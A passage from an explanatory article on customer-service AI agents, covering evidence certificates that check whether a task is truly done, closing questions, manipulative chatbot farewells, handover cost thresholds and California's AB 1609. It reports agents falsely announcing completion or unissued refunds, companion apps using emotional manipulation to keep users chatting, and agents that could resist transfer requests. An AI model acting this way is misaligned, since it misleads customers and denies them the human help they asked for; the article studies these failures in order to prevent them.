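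4. The fixed program, which contains no language model, first confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this log, and that it leaves out no required claim. It then confirms that every cited entry exists, succeeded and concerns the right thing, and it recalculates each value.
5. If every check passes, the program returns "complete". If any check fails, it returns "continue" with the reasons, and the agent can try again.

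Liu writes the decision as *V*(*C*, *E*, *R*), where *C* is the certificate, *E* the log of evidence and *R* the trusted list. The same inputs always produce the same decision, which is an advantage over an LLM judge. A company can also look up afterwards exactly which check failed. The program can't detect whether a task has become impossible, so that requires a separate rule.

Liu first tested ECT on 288 frozen snapshots, one for each of eight faults in each of 36 tasks. ECT approved none of them. An existing program for deciding when agents may stop approved 252, which is every snapshot for seven of the eight faults. A language model that read the full log approved only 56, but it also refused to approve half of the 36 snapshots in which the work was properly finished.

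ECT's perfect score here is limited evidence that it works, because Liu designed the faults to break the rules ECT enforces, and acknowledges that this favours it. Switching off one check at a time gave a more informative result. Without the check for missing claims, ECT approved all 36 certificates that left out part of the answer, the same kind of fault as the forgotten address.

In the second test, Liu let agents act on 22 new tasks. Each task had two starting points, one with the work properly finished and one with something missing that the agent could still fix. Liu ran each task three times from each starting point, for 66 runs per starting point. The main comparison was a controller that was built around the existing stopping program and made one attempt to recover when the agent got stuck.

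| | ECT | Comparison controller | Language model reading the full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported early endings, out of 66 unfinished | 0 | 40 | 18 |
| Refusals to finish, out of 66 finished | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Supported completions, out of 132 | 97 | 92 | 64 |

ECT therefore stopped the false endings without reducing completions. The difference between 97 and 92 is too small to show that it completes more. Each run took an average of 0.90 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 2.3 more seconds than with the controller. The estimated cost was about a quarter of a cent, which is very little for a shop that pays $0.99 per resolution.

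The counts also imply that ECT turned only about five of the controller's 40 wrong endings into completed tasks and left the other 35 open, which Liu doesn't emphasize. Since ECT never refused properly finished work, its 97 completions should include all 66 of those runs, which leaves 31 from the unfinished ones. By the same reasoning, the controller completed 26 of the unfinished tasks and wrongly ended the other 40. For a customer, an open task is better than a false "all done", but only if the agent tells her the task isn't done before stopping, or finds her a person. A shop that installed the check without planning for those cases might replace false successes with conversations that neither finish the task nor get the customer help.

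All the tasks were synthetic and involved looking up values, adding up totals, ranking items, and comparing dates. None required the agent to change a record or talk to a customer. Liu used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, and no outside group had reported reproducing the results when the paper appeared. Applying ECT to refunds is a natural extension of the idea, but it goes beyond what Liu tested.

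For the coat, the trusted list might require that a $120 refund exists for that order and that the unsent order has the new address. It might count only the results of reading the two order records as evidence.

| What goes wrong | Would ECT permit "complete"? |
|---|---|
| The agent forgets the address | No, because a required claim is missing |
| The agent announces a refund it never issued | No, because no log entry supports it |
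| The new address is only in her profile | No, because the entry concerns the wrong record |
| She also asked for a receipt, and the list omits it | Yes |
| Her bank rejects the refund next week | Yes |
| A faulty tool logs a refund that doesn't exist | Yes |
| The certificate is right, but the message says the money has arrived | Yes, unless the program also controls the message |

The shop can deal with the last of these by generating the message's factual sentences from the certificate and letting the model write only the rest.

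The omitted receipt is the most serious gap for customer service. The requirements in Liu's tests were known in advance, but a customer adds hers during the conversation. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which proposes a related scheme for checking the results of agent tests, also argues more generally that a checker needs a sufficient record for each claim and a fixed set of claims that makes omissions visible. If the agent that does the work also writes the list, it can leave out the same request it forgot to carry out, such as a change of address. A second model could draft the list from the customer's messages, and the customer is the best person to correct it. The agent might write, "You'd like $120 back for the coat, and your new address on the order that hasn't shipped. Is there something else?"

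### Asking for "something else"

Researchers have studied that question in medicine, where patients also tend to mention one problem and hold back another. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review, reports that patients bring an average of three concerns to a visit, but an opening such as "What can I do for you today?" often brings out only one.

Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested two ways of asking patients about their remaining concerns in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*. The study included 20 family doctors in the United States and 224 patients, who listed their concerns before the visit. Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. Then half the doctors asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" and the other half asked the same question with "something else".

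When doctors asked patients about "something else", it eliminated 78% of the concerns that would otherwise have gone unmet. Asking about "anything else" had no detectable effect. Neither question made visits longer. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary from the US agency that funded the study, reports that among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything". The usual explanation is that "any" belongs in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain"), so using it in the question encourages patients to say no.

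*Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018) reports a later British trial with 21 doctors and 320 patients. Heritage was on the team. The choice between "any" and "some" seemed to have no effect on how many concerns patients raised. But there was little room for improvement, because only 9 of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising everything they had planned to. Half the patients whose doctors asked no special question brought up further concerns unprompted. The British question, "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", also differed from the American one. Few people would say it, and it may not work the way "something else" does.

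Leydon and colleagues suggest that the timing of the question may matter more than its wording. That could be right, but their trial didn't test it. Both groups of trained doctors asked early, and patients in the untrained group discussed about as many concerns as patients of the trained doctors.

In both trials, the doctors asked just after the patient had explained the first problem, so the studies support asking at the start, when the agent makes its list, more directly than asking just before the close. Doctors also have practical reasons to ask early. Summers, Moore and colleagues (2016) interviewed 18 of the British doctors for *Soliciting additional concerns in the primary care consultation*, and one described spending the visit on a minor complaint and then hearing about a major problem in the last minute. *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* argues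 that asking early may matter even more by phone and video, where clinicians miss signs that a patient is worried and get questions that begin "Before you hang up".

The agent should ask about other requests early, and once more before it closes the conversation. The final question is an easy safeguard, and using "something else" is sensible because it takes no extra effort. But no shop should expect it to prevent 78% of forgotten requests, because its customers aren't in the position of a patient who has made an appointment and sits facing a doctor waiting for an answer. A customer can type both requests in her first message, and she can close the window at any time. The shop can easily test the wording by giving each version to half its customers and counting how many add a request and how many contact it again within a week.

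Sometimes the question is out of place. One doctor in Summers's study felt "soppy" asking it when a patient had just listed six problems, and another thought it would belittle the trouble of someone in tears. An agent should also leave it out if the customer has said the two requests are all she wants, because asking anyway suggests it didn't read her message.

### Closing takes two

Customers may also hold back a request without meaning to. Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening up Closings*, studied recordings of ordinary conversations and noticed that people often wait to raise a matter until it fits something the other person has said. The right moment may never come. They mention a group of engineering students who arranged a meeting with their dean to air complaints but raised none. One explained that "the conversation never got around to that."

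Calls and visits with an obvious purpose make this more likely, because both sides expect to finish when the first topic does. A student visiting a teacher's office might start with "Two things" to guard against that. If a customer calls about a refund and doesn't mention a second issue at the start, the agent may wrap up as soon as the refund is settled.

Schegloff and Sacks mainly asked how two people manage to stop talking at the same time. The end of one person's turn normally makes it the other's turn to speak, so someone who just falls silent hasn't left the conversation. The other person attributes the silence to them and may take it for anger or rudeness. A pair of goodbyes solves the problem, because the second goodbye shows that its speaker has understood the first and agrees to stop.

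Before saying goodbye, people usually take a step that matters more for an agent than the goodbye itself. One person says "OK" or "well" and adds nothing, passing up a turn and leaving the other person free to raise anything that hasn't come up yet. If the other person also answers "OK", the closing has begun. If not, the conversation goes on, sometimes for a long time. In one 85-page transcript, the first such chance to close comes on page 20.

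This explains what is wrong with "You're all set. Have a lovely day!" It announces the end and says goodbye in one message, so the customer has no natural place to say "And my address?" The agent should report, ask its question, and say goodbye only after she has answered. Schegloff and Sacks also note that when the person who received a call tries to close and the caller doesn't go along, the caller may be dissatisfied with how the matter was resolved. In customer service, the caller is nearly always the customer. If the agent starts to wrap up and she answers "So when will it arrive?", it should reopen the request and not just repeat its summary.

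The analysis applies only partly to chat, because it describes people talking in person or by telephone, where both can hear a pause. In a chat, a pause may mean that the customer is looking for her order number or making tea. People also often leave chatbots without saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye. They found one in 23.2% of conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot, and in 11.5% and 11.8% of conversations with two newer companions built on language models. If so few people say goodbye to a chatbot that acts as a friend, a shop can't expect many goodbyes either. An agent can give customers the chance to agree to end the conversation, but it can't insist that they respond.

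### When the customer goes quiet

Even in chat, it helps to know whose turn it was to reply when the conversation went quiet. An agent should check this before it treats a quiet customer as finished.

| The agent's last message | What her silence may mean | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| It said it would do something | She is waiting | Do it, or say that it can't |
| It asked for something it needs | She is busy, doesn't know or has given up | Remind her once, then put the request on hold and say what is missing |
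| It gave general advice | It may have helped or not | Say how to come back, and record the outcome as unknown |
| It reported checked results and asked about something else | She probably has nothing to add | Send a short final message and close |

The case in the first row is the most likely to go wrong. If an agent writes "I'll update your address now" without calling a tool, its loop ends there, and the customer has no reason to write again because she thinks it is working. The program can catch many of these cases by blocking any promise of immediate action that comes without a tool call.

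The last row is the only one where the shop can say with much confidence that her requests were met. That confidence comes from the state checks, and her silence adds very little to it. The shop should record what the checks found and leave blank whether she was happy, regardless of what its vendor bills for.

Since an agent can wait at almost no cost, it has little need for the kind of timer that cut off customers at the food-delivery company. If the shop has to close idle chats for other reasons, the agent's final message should be useful to a customer reading it the next day. The agent should state what she has and what she must do, as in "Your refund is pending. I haven't changed your address, because I still need the new postcode. Reply here and I'll carry on", rather than just "This chat has closed due to inactivity". A reply should bring her back to the same request with its history.

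### Replies that hold people back

An agent can also prolong a conversation that the customer wants to end. The clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with a chatbot. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they gain from longer conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues tested six of these apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation, from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and it produced none. The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics:

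- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving hurts the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- talking as if the user needed permission to go, or physically holding them back

These tactics prolong conversations. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite farewell. Curiosity and anger accounted for much of the effect, and the researchers detected no contribution from enjoyment. Of 250 participants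 who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it.

A shop's agent has less reason to behave like this when it is rewarded for completing tasks. The incentive returns if the company also rewards it for sales or for talking customers out of cancelling. If a customer writes "please cancel my subscription, bye", the agent should cancel it and confirm that it has done so. An agent that answers "Wait, don't you want to see your special offer?" is using the second tactic on the list.

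The agent should ask the closing question only once and treat "no", "bye" or "that's all" as final, because repeating it could hold people back. If a customer says goodbye while something is still unresolved, the agent should tell her, because she may not know. It should give her all the information at once so that she can leave: "Your parcel is still going to Mill Road. You can change that until 6 pm by replying here. Goodbye." A message like "Before you go, there's a problem with your order" keeps her in the conversation by making her curious, because it doesn't tell her what the problem is.

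### Ending an abusive conversation

An agent can reasonably end a conversation that the customer wants to continue if the customer keeps sending threats or degrading messages after a clear warning and the agent can do nothing more to help. Swearing about a missing refund doesn't qualify, since it is mostly frustration about the refund. Before closing, the agent should say which requests are still open and give another way to reach the company, and it should not cancel anything it has already agreed to. It shouldn't end the conversation if the customer mentions self-harm or immediate danger. The company should count these endings separately from completed tasks and have a person read them. Otherwise, an agent would be rewarded for treating its most difficult customers as abusive.

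## When to hand the conversation to a person

Most customers who need an employee are perfectly polite. Five situations call for a handover, and a different thing should settle each one.

| Situation | Example at the shop | What should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | "Can I talk to someone about this?" | Her request |
| Policy requires a person | Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval | The shop's rule |
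| The agent lacks the authority or the tool | Only the warehouse can stop a packed parcel | The agent's list of tools and permissions |
| Attempts have stalled | The refund tool has failed three times | A count |
| A mistake would be costly | The refund would go to a card she has reported stolen | An estimate of the risk |

Only the last of these requires the agent to estimate a probability. Ordinary code can and should enforce policies, permissions and counts, because being very confident about a $120 refund doesn't give an agent permission to issue it.

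τ²-bench's transfer rule considers only the agent's tools and not the customer's wishes, so an agent tuned on that test could learn to keep people who ask for an employee.

### A request is different from a prediction

An agent may wrongly predict that a customer will need a person, and checking her order further may show that it can help. If she asks for a person, the agent doesn't have to predict whether she needs one. She may have a reason she hasn't typed, or she may not trust the agent after a bad answer, so its confidence that it could solve her problem doesn't matter. In some places, the law also gives her a right to a person within a set time.

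Agents should overrule customers who suggest the wrong remedy for a problem. In *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), τ²-bench's simulated customers suggested wrong remedies, such as upgrading to business class to fix an unrelated problem. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 89.2% to 79.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 85.6% to 53.8%, even though the customers had instructions to give way if the agent objected. An agent can check whether a remedy is right, but "I want to talk to someone" isn't a claim to check, so an agent trained to resist bad advice should still accept it.

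Some messages are ambiguous. According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Fin hands over at once when a customer clearly asks for a person. It only offers a handover if she types "agent" or "support" without making her meaning clear, or asks how to contact support. It also only offers one if she asks for a person straight after Fin introduces itself. That last exception is harder to defend, since a clear request is just as clear in the first message. Intercom may want to learn what the problem is first, but an agent can do that without making her wait for it:

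> I've put you in the queue for a colleague, and the wait is about ten minutes. If you tell me what it's about, I can look into it in the meantime.

A user waiting for a person keeps her place in the queue however she answers the agent. If nobody is on duty, the agent should say so, say when someone will be, and offer to leave the request for them.

### The cost threshold

When the customer hasn't asked for a person and no rule requires one, the shop can compare costs. Let *e* be the chance that the agent's closing is wrong, for example because the refund was never issued or the advice was false. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong closing and *H* the cost of a handover. Closing costs *e* × *L* on average and handing over costs *H*, so the agent should hand over when

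*e* > *H* / *L*

If a handover costs $6 and wrongly closing a conversation costs $40, the assistant should hand over when its chance of error is above 15%. At a 10% chance of error, closing costs $4 on average, less than a handover. At 30% it costs $12, twice as much as a handover. *Act or Escalate?* proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the assistant's estimate of its own accuracy is right.

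The threshold moves a lot with the numbers that go into it.

| Case | Cost of a handover | Cost of a wrong closing | Hand over above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | $6 | $40 | 15% |
| The refund might go to a thief | $6 | $200 | 3% |
| The shop ignores the customer's losses | $6 | $10 | 60% |
| The employee is also wrong 5% of the time | $6, plus $2 for errors | $40 | 20% |
| A long queue | $12 | $40 | 30% |

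The third row is the most worrying. A shop that counts only its own costs could set *L* very low, and its agent could then follow the formula and still close conversations that it was more likely than not to get wrong.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) does not assume that whoever receives the request always gets it right, and the fourth row follows that approach. If employees' mistakes also cost $40, an employee who is wrong 5% of the time adds an average of $2 to the cost of each handover.

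### Another attempt

The agent can also try again before it decides. Suppose an attempt costs $1 in the customer's time and patience and works with probability *r*, and the agent hands over if it fails. Trying first then costs $1 + (1 − *r*) × $6 on average, which is less than the $6 cost of handing over immediately whenever *r* is above 17%. Retrying a refund tool that timed out once probably has a better chance than that, but a refund that the agent has only a 10% chance of settling should go straight to a person.

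That calculation assumes the agent can tell when an attempt has failed. If one failure in five looks like a success, the agent wrongly closes some conversations, which costs $40 each time, and *r* has to be above 61% for another attempt to be worth the money. State checks therefore make it reasonable to attempt much harder requests.

*Customer Service Operations* models a service desk as an ordered list of possible solutions, each with its own handling time and chance of working. After each failure, the employee either tries the next solution or transfers the customer to an expert. The best choice depends on which attempt just failed and on how busy the desk and the experts are, so a single limit on attempts can only be a rough guide.

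Failed attempts can also make the eventual handover less useful. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment from August 2024 on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent on standard requests and took over when necessary, while the others handled every chat themselves. A comparison of service before and after automation is still missing, and this experiment comes closer to one than the studies of human staff do, although a person was responsible for every chat.

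With the agent, chats were shorter on average. The share of customers who contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days changed little, but ratings fell substantially for the kinds of request the agent handled. The outcome depended on why a worker took over:

- If the request was beyond the agent's abilities, the takeover preserved the quality of service.
- If monitoring software called the worker in because the customer was frustrated, the takeover was less effective. Workers sent fewer messages and did less to look for information or propose solutions.
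- If workers stepped in on their own judgement, before the frustration had set in, they kept up their effort better and ratings fell less.

The study randomly assigned which workers had an agent, but not which chats went wrong or when someone stepped in. Angry customers may have had harder problems. Pay may also have affected the results, because the paper mentions a quality bonus only for chats that workers handled without the agent. Even so, the results are a good reason to count failed attempts and hand the chat to a person before the customer gets angry. Fin may instead try again after it detects anger. Intercom says this is intentional, because escalating too early makes Fin less effective.

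Fin can also ask an employee for help instead of trying again alone or handing over the conversation. With the "Ask for input" setting, it shows the employee its draft and what it needs to know, then answers the customer itself. If this takes $2 of the employee's time and the employee's answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. A business can also set Fin to send its draft if nobody answers in time, but that would remove the employee's check when employees are busiest.

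### When other customers are waiting

A fixed price for a handover makes sense if the shop can always hire more staff. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) argues that a fixed price is wrong for a team of fixed size, because each handover also delays later customers. Suppose an employee spends five minutes on our customer, and twelve people who arrive later each wait five minutes longer. If the shop values a minute of waiting at 10 cents, the delay costs $6. This raises the total cost of the handover to $12 and doubles the threshold to 30%.

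In their model, the best threshold rises as the queue grows and falls when the agent becomes less reliable, as it might after the shop changes its returns policy. Both can happen at once. If demand is high enough and the agent unreliable enough, no threshold keeps errors acceptable without the queue growing indefinitely, and the shop needs more staff or a better agent.

The mathematics is sound, but it gives an understaffed shop a reason to close more conversations badly. When the queue is long, a callback is usually better, because the customer can get on with her day and still reach a person. The other reasons for a handover also apply however long the queue is, since the agent still can't approve a refund that needs a manager.

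### When the agent misjudges its own chances

The threshold is only as good as the estimate of *e*. If an agent underestimates its chance of error by 20 percentage points, a 15% threshold is effectively 35%. When the true chance of a wrong closing is 30%, the agent estimates 10% and closes the conversation, at an average cost of $12 when a handover would have cost $6. An agent that overestimates its chance of error sends employees requests that it could have met.

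Models overestimate their accuracy more often than they underestimate it. *Act or Escalate?* found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case. An average can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated itself by up to 27 on some judgements about toxic comments. A shop should therefore compare its assistant's confidence with its accuracy separately for each kind of request, such as refunds or address changes.

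Telling a model how much worse a wrong answer is than a handover helps little unless the model also reasons about it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made the choice with the lower expected loss in 62% of cases, and in 64% when the prompt said that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a handover. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 79%. Further training on worked examples raised it to 100%, as long as the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the same four-to-one ratio. Models can learn the calculation easily, but it requires an accuracy figure that service agents are rarely given.

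Shaikh uses mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, that better estimates of success matter more than a cleverer rule for acting on them. The supporting test on real models was small, and in it one coding model passed work to a larger one, not to a person.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) models a system that learns whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. If the system overestimates its accuracy on one kind of request, it stops passing those requests to the expert and never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. The paper's solution is to assume the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far, so the system hands over more requests while it has few reviews. A shop can find missing refunds by checking its refund records, without handing over any conversations. For advice that leaves no such record, someone has to read a sample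 of the conversations that the agent closed.

### Fin's handover model

*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes a separate model that Intercom built to decide when Fin should hand a conversation to a person. The model chooses whether to hand over, offer a handover, or let Fin answer. It reads the conversation together with the business's guidelines, such as an instruction to hand over anyone who asks about a specific order. It also assigns the reason to one of eight categories and cites any guideline it applied, so the business can see which guideline caused a handover.

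Intercom previously used a general language model for these decisions. It first tried replacing that model with smaller ones trained on 100,000 examples labelled by a language model. The final version is an encoder, a model that classifies text rather than writing it, trained on 4 million examples. It chose the right action 97.4% of the time on Intercom's evaluation set. In service, it handles 90% of cases with more than 98% accuracy. A language model handles the rest, which are mostly very long or complex.

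Those figures depend on who decided what the right action was. In the first attempt, the labels came from a language model, so accuracy meant agreement with that model. Yarullin doesn't say where the labels for the final version came from. The team examined cases where the new and old models disagreed and reports that the new one was often better, but it doesn't describe how it judged them. It also doesn't say that anyone checked the labels against what happened to the customers.

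A model can also have high accuracy while missing many handovers if few messages call for one. If 50 out of 1,000 messages do, a model that never hands anyone over would be 95% accurate. A model that missed 20 of the 50 and got everything else right would be 98% accurate, but 40% of the customers who needed a person wouldn't get one.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) gives a more useful pair of figures for an agent that sorts urgent cases in a regulated field. Precision is the share of its handovers that were warranted, and recall is the share of warranted handovers that it made. Both were above 90%. In the example above, precision would be 100% but recall would be only 60%, meaning that 40% of the warranted handovers were missed.

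Intercom then compared its new model with the old system in an A/B test, which gives each version to a different group of customers. With the new model, the resolution rate rose by a statistically significant amount, though Yarullin doesn't say how much. The cost per resolution fell by about 3%, and decisions came half a second sooner.

A rise in resolutions can't show that handover decisions improved, because the count would also rise if the model wrongly kept more customers with Fin. "Hard" resolutions, which Yarullin describes as confirmed, also rose significantly, and this is the best evidence against that explanation. Some customers probably got help from Fin that they would otherwise have waited for. But the test results don't include what happened to customers who needed a person and didn't get one, or how many of them came back by phone or email.

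Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (February 2026) announced that Fin had become much better at following businesses' instructions not to hand conversations to a person. Such a rule can be sensible, for example if customers keep reaching employees to ask about opening hours, but it can also trap people in a conversation with Fin. According to Intercom's current documentation, Fin may not always follow the rule when a customer clearly asks for a human. That is the right exception, but customers can't know from "may not always" whether they will get through.

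### Letting fixed rules decide

A company can also take the final decision away from the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system, already in use, in which a language model can propose a handover but ordinary code decides. The code keeps a running record of the conversation, including how often the agent has asked for clarification and whether the customer has requested a person. A word such as "agent" doesn't trigger a transfer by itself.

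This makes decisions predictable, and an overconfident model can't overrule them. Their quality depends on the limits the company sets, which Wu and colleagues treat as configuration and did not test. Reviewers judged 89.5% of sampled sessions correct under the new system and 79.0% under an older one, but those figures are for the whole system, not for handovers alone.

The record also resets when the subject changes. If the reset clears requests for a person, a customer who asks to speak to someone about her refund and then mentions her address might have to ask again. A clear request for a person should bypass the counts.

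### What the employee should receive

A handover is useful only if the employee can continue from where the agent stopped. For the customer whose parcel is already packed, the note might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Her request, in her own words | "I want my $120 back for the coat, and my other order should go to my new flat" |
| Done and verified | $120 refund issued at 2:02 pm, shown as pending in the order record |
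| Tried and failed | Address change at 2:03 pm, rejected because the order is packed |
| Why she needs a person | Only the warehouse can stop the parcel, and only until 6 pm |
| What the agent told her | The money should arrive by Friday, and a colleague can stop the parcel |
| Suggested next step | Stop the parcel and send it to the new address |

The note should include the agent's promises because the employee has to keep them or explain why the shop can't. The agent should label its suggestion as a suggestion so that the employee doesn't mistake a guess for something the agent has checked.

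*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) recommends similar contents for the handover note: the full conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when it failed and the reason for the handover. The paper's prototype succeeded in 83.6% of runs, compared with 75.8% without the monitoring program that triggers handovers. This improvement isn't evidence that the note helps, because only 3 of the prototype's 517 runs ended in a handover, and only one of those succeeded.

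In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, employees see the customer's question, the necessary context, the agent's attempted answer and the evidence it drew on. Fin passes on less by default. According to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*, it opens a new conversation in the company's help desk and adds a summary of the old one as an internal note. A summary is quick to read, but if the agent has mistakenly treated a refund as issued, the summary will probably repeat the mistake. The shop can avoid this by filling in the "done and verified" line directly from its records.

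According to *Customer Service Operations*, a warm transfer saves the expert time, but the employee making it may have to wait with the customer until an expert is free. For human staff, a cold transfer can therefore be more profitable when other customers are arriving and experts are scarce. An AI agent can serve other customers while it waits with one, so it has much less reason to make a cold transfer. The paper notes that chatbots typically can't make warm transfers, but a shop that can pass on a complete note has little reason to make a cold one. Customers in the paper's survey preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait.

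### Needless handovers and the case for automation first

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) counts a transfer to a person as a failure when the agent could have completed or refused the request itself. In one example, a customer wants a price difference put on a gift card after the refund has already gone to PayPal. The agent explains that it can process an exchange only once per order, so it can't make the change. An employee bound by the same rule could only give the customer the same answer after a wait. If the customer disputes the rule or asks for a person anyway, the transfer is no longer unnecessary.

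The business case for trying the agent first is strong when the agent is unlikely to make a mistake. At a 5% chance of error, a thousand closings cost the shop and its customers $2,000 in mistakes, while a thousand handovers cost $6,000. Customers also get their answers at once. Those who need a person may benefit too. In the Alibaba experiment, Wang and colleagues found that workers with an AI agent switched away less often from the chats that needed a person, and spent less time away from them. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats a chatbot backed by a person for whatever it can't resolve as the standard example in customer support, and concludes from earlier studies that replacing people entirely is often undesirable.

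Broad handover rules can waste much of this benefit. In Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*, Declan Ivory, the company's vice-president of customer support, warns that such rules make handovers spike, partly because most customers accept an offered handover even when the AI agent could have solved the problem. Ivory recommends writing rules for the narrowest situation that requires a person. "Escalate when the customer wants to discuss billing", for example, is too broad because it covers many questions that the agent can answer.

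This is reasonable advice from a company that usually earns nothing when Fin hands over a conversation. But Ivory gives no figures, and a customer who accepts the offer may prefer a person. That isn't a mistake, even if the agent could have solved the problem. Employees can mark handovers they thought unnecessary, as Ivory also suggests, but they can't see the customers who should have reached them but didn't.

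Ivory's own team was more cautious when it had reason to doubt the agent. During a period of frequent price changes, it sent every pricing and billing question to employees and improved the material Fin draws on before letting Fin answer them again.

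## What the law requires when a customer wants a person

From January 1, 2027, when a Californian asks a large company for a person, the company will have to try to connect her within 15 minutes or else give her an appointment. New York City has proposed a rule that depends less on time limits and more on whether the automated service helps customers. Both measures deal much more directly with assistants that fail to transfer customers to a person than with assistants that wrongly treat a task as completed.

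### California's AB 1609

The governor signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and it protects customers whose account address is in California. The online clothes shop would therefore have to be a big chain. If it were, it would have these duties:

| Subject | What the shop must do |
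|---|---|
| Disclosure | Never present a chatbot as human, and say clearly that it isn't one if a reasonable person would probably be misled |
| Asking for a person | Offer a simple way to ask, wherever it provides customer service, at least during regular business hours |
| After she asks | Make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes, or to give her an appointment within one business day |
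| Once she is connected | Make a good-faith effort to keep each hold to 15 minutes and all her waiting to one hour |
| Phone number | Post it clearly on the website, if the shop sells online and has a phone service |

A customer can ask for a person through a menu, a spoken request or any commonly understood command, so typing "Can I talk to someone?" should be enough. The statute's term for that person is "customer service agent", which includes contractors.

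The 15 minutes are a target, not a guarantee. A business shows good faith by using commercially reasonable standards designed to meet the target. If its staffing normally meets the target, the business probably doesn't break the law when one customer waits 25 minutes.

AB 1609 also lets the business choose between connecting the customer to a person and booking an appointment. Suppose she asks at 2 pm for someone to stop her parcel before a 6 pm deadline. An appointment at 11 the next morning would comply with the text but come too late to stop the parcel.

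Some common settings in service software could lead a covered business to break the law. Fin, for example, can collect information before it transfers a customer, but the 15 minutes start when she asks for a person, so those questions use up part of the time. A rule telling an agent not to escalate would also be risky if it blocked clear requests for a person.

The law has many exceptions. The 15-minute target doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and a business that has no phone service on January 1, 2027 doesn't have to start one if customers can promptly reach a person in another way. Hospitals and credit-reporting agencies are exempt, as are phone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. Outages and emergencies can excuse a failure to comply.

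Two of the definitions are unclear. "Regular business hours" are the hours when a business customarily provides customer service, and they "include" ten hours a day over five days or eight hours a day over seven. It is unclear whether that is a minimum. The definition of "services" excludes "services or parts of services" that offer a free option with a chance to pay later. A broad reading could exclude paying subscribers of any service that also has a free version.

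Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so customers can't sue under it. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Some summaries mention only the larger figure, which was the single maximum in the April version of the bill. The statute doesn't say whether each customer counts as a separate violation. If each does, failing 1,000 customers could cost nearly $10 million, or about 2% of annual revenue for the smallest business covered. If those failures counted together as a first violation, the maximum would be $5,000.

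### How five minutes became fifteen

AB 1609 was much stricter in March than when it passed. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows most of the changes in its successive summaries, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the June version.

| Version | Time to reach a person | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| March | 5 minutes | $10,000, for a pattern or practice of violations |
| April | 15 minutes | $10,000 |
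| June | 15 minutes, or one hour by appointment | $5,000, then $10,000 |
| Final | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | $5,000, then $10,000 |

The March version also required businesses to set up a complaints process for customers who could not get help from a person, but that requirement was gone by April.

The April version would also have required an estimate of the wait, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It would have let customers choose whether to wait or make an appointment, and whether to talk by text, email or telephone. None of this is in the final law. The estimate is the most regrettable loss, since it costs a business little and helps a customer with a 6 pm deadline decide whether to wait.

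### New York City's proposal

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published its proposal on October 20, 2026, but it is not yet law. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reported that a public hearing would take place on November 19 and that the start date would depend on the number of comments, with a transition period after that. The comment period runs into December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

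The consultant Brinsa gives a detailed account of the draft. A business would commit a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice if it promised customer service and then, repeatedly and unreasonably, did either of these things:

- sent people to menus that don't address their problem
- gave them unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information

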